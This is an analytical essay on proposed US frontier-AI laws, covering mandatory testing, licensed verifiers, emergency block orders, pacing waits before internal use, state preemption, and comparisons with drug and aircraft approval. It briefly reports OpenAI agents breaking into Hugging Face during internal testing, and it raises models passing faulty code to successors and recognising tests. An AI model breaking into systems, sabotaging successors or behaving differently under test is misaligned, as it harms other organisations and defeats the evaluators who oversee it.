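No developer in any tier has to pass a test before releasing a model. At the pace of OpenAI's releases in 2026, a verifier's report could arrive after several launches. But a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring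 more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order.

The July bill would also have limited the government's power by making this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have made it harder for the government to force a withdrawal like that of Claude Fable 5.

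The SAFE AI Act is the broadest proposal. In a November outline, its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, proposed civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the December draft, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

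Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait the draft's biggest problem. But the July FRONTIER Act might have been just as slow. It gave the regulator up to 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and very large developers then had a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the regulator had taken all 180 days and issued that licence the same day, the deadline would have come about 18 months after the bill became law.

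### The fight over state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed or considered safety rules for frontier developers, and companies would prefer one federal standard. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on the development of models. More than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to remove that part, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would displace so much state law.

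As late as September, a Senate draft that would have let the government block unsafe models would also have overridden state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of the three main December proposals overrides stronger state laws. Keeping those laws protects the public if the federal rules turn out to be weak, but a developer could still face different duties in different states. The extra cost would be small if the states accepted the same audit, and much larger if each required its own test.

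Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when the current session ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump could still veto a bill. Of the three December proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

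A wait before internal use would give testers time to find a flaw before a model could pass it on, for example by writing faulty code for its successor. It would also slow developers down, because delays to internal use can add up from one model to the next. Anthropic planned to try a wait of only two weeks. Similarly, the SAFE AI Act would let the testing centre limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

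Both proposals need a way to tell when a model is "much stronger". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A legal limit based on perplexity would give developers a strong reason to game it.

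Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry shaping regulation for its own benefit. Large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and a rule that slows everyone down could help whoever is ahead when it takes effect.

Anthropic has given Sacks some evidence. In October it circulated its own draft bill, which would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation, a spokesperson said in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

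The charge fits that draft better than it fits Amodei's November plan, since Anthropic would be among the first companies to face the wait or a ban on training. It fits the White House accord, which Sacks praised, even better, because the companies meet regularly under it to set their own safety standards.

### Companies that say no

A coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate in September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls for a law requiring every AI developer, including those that haven't volunteered, to have independent monitors inside the company.

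Most leading American developers already give testers access to their models before release, so access is probably the smaller part of the problem. When testing is voluntary, testers can't make a company fix what they find, and the Belfer Center found few public signs that companies do. Testers also can't see what a company does with a model internally, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. A law that only required companies to submit finished models would therefore change little. It would change much more if it covered internal use and required companies to respond to serious findings.

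Requiring tests by law could also make developers less open. Companies now share unprotected models and technical details voluntarily. If a bad result could stop a launch, they would have a reason to share only what the law required. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act gives verifiers a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, but verifiers would still have to know what to ask for.

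### Equal terms and small developers

When testing is voluntary, a company that agrees to wait for it can fall behind competitors that don't. The best competitive argument for requiring tests by law is that it can hold all American companies to the same schedule. This works only if regulators treat companies alike. If they cleared one company's model in 10 days and a rival's in 40, the law itself would put the rival at a disadvantage.

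The bills' size thresholds should protect most start-ups. A hypothetical $5 million audit would equal 0.5% of the $1 billion minimum in AI spending for a large developer under the July FRONTIER Act, and a start-up that adapts someone else's model wouldn't need an audit. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bill with Trahan, said it focuses oversight on the largest developers (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

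However, the thresholds could exempt a dangerous developer. A company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on training and sold almost nothing would avoid the audit. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though, as training becomes more efficient, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could be as capable as one above that threshold today.

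Larger companies have other objections. A policy director at the trade group NetChoice said the auditing and data-sharing rules in the Great American AI Act could put trade secrets at risk (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The July FRONTIER Act would reduce, but not remove, the risk of a leak by letting developers impose confidentiality rules on auditors and make them read documents on the premises.

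### Models that a law can't reach

American law can apply to a Chinese company that does business in the United States, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The July FRONTIER Act lists the release of a model's weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. That makes sense for American open-weight models, which the White House's voluntary framework exempts, but it wouldn't affect weights that a developer publishes in Beijing.

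Open-weight models have been only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that continues, keeping an American model off the market because of its hacking skills would delay criminals' access to those skills by a few months at most. The delay is useful if defenders use it to fix their software, so a temporary order makes more sense for this risk than a permanent ban.

Blocking a model can do more about accidents involving the model itself. If an American company's agents keep breaking into other companies' systems, stopping the company from running them removes that danger, whatever Chinese developers do.

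### Are the measurements good enough to block a release?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, points out that the effectiveness of compulsory testing depends on whether the testing centre can keep up with releases. It also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

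Supporters of private verifiers argue that the science of testing is still weak. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues against simply paying the centre to run the tests because "the tests don’t exist yet". Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world outcomes (Capitol Releases).

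Competition may produce better tests, but it may also produce more lenient ones, because developers would choose and pay their verifiers. The July bill has some protection against this. The regulator would have to determine that a verifier was independent of the industry before licensing it, and could revoke the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. But evidence of inadequate protection might emerge only after an accident.

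The certainty that officials need before blocking a model depends on how much harm they expect:

chance of disaster needed to justify a block = cost of the block / harm it would prevent

Suppose blocking a model's release for 90 days costs its developer and customers $500 million. To justify the block, officials would need to think it would prevent a $1 billion disaster that was otherwise at least 50% likely, or a $100 billion disaster that was at least 0.5% likely. A rough test might therefore justify blocking a model because it could help someone build a biological weapon, but not because it is modestly better at hacking.

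Tests are also better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If testers use a model to take over a computer, they have shown that it can be done. If they fail, the model may still be dangerous, because they may have missed the right attack or the model may have recognised the test. This is a problem for the MONITOR Act, because approval before every release would require someone to decide that a model was safe enough. I think current tests support a narrower power to stop a release after testers have demonstrated a serious danger, with a deadline and a right to challenge the decision.

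Even that power needs agreed criteria for how serious a finding is, which the government and Anthropic lacked in their dispute over Fable 5.

### Drugs and aircraft

Supporters of licensing often compare AI models to medicines. A drug company has to run trials and show the Food and Drug Administration that its product works and is acceptably safe. But a drug is a fixed substance with particular uses, while a model does thousands of jobs and can behave differently after someone changes its instructions. Drug trials also don't have to account for patients trying to use the medicine as a weapon. The agency usually aims to review a new drug within ten months, and a frontier developer may replace its model several times in that period.

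AI testing could borrow one useful idea from drug approval, where companies pay fees that cover much of the cost of the reviews. The July FRONTIER Act would charge large developers only enough to run its registration scheme. If five developers each paid $20 million a year for testing, the centre would have ten times its current allocation. The fee should be fixed so that the centre doesn't depend on keeping any one company happy.

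Aircraft certification looks more like the proposed system of private verifiers. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies each new design, but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. This uses engineers who know the aircraft well, and flying has become very safe under it. But the system failed with Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing played down a new flight-control system to regulators, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 then killed 346 people. The United States grounded the aircraft for about 20 months.

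The July FRONTIER Act would keep verifiers further from developers than that, since a developer's own employees couldn't serve as verifiers. But aircraft inspectors have advantages that AI testers lack. They can calculate the load that will break a wing, draw on decades of accident investigations, and trust that the wing won't behave differently during a test.
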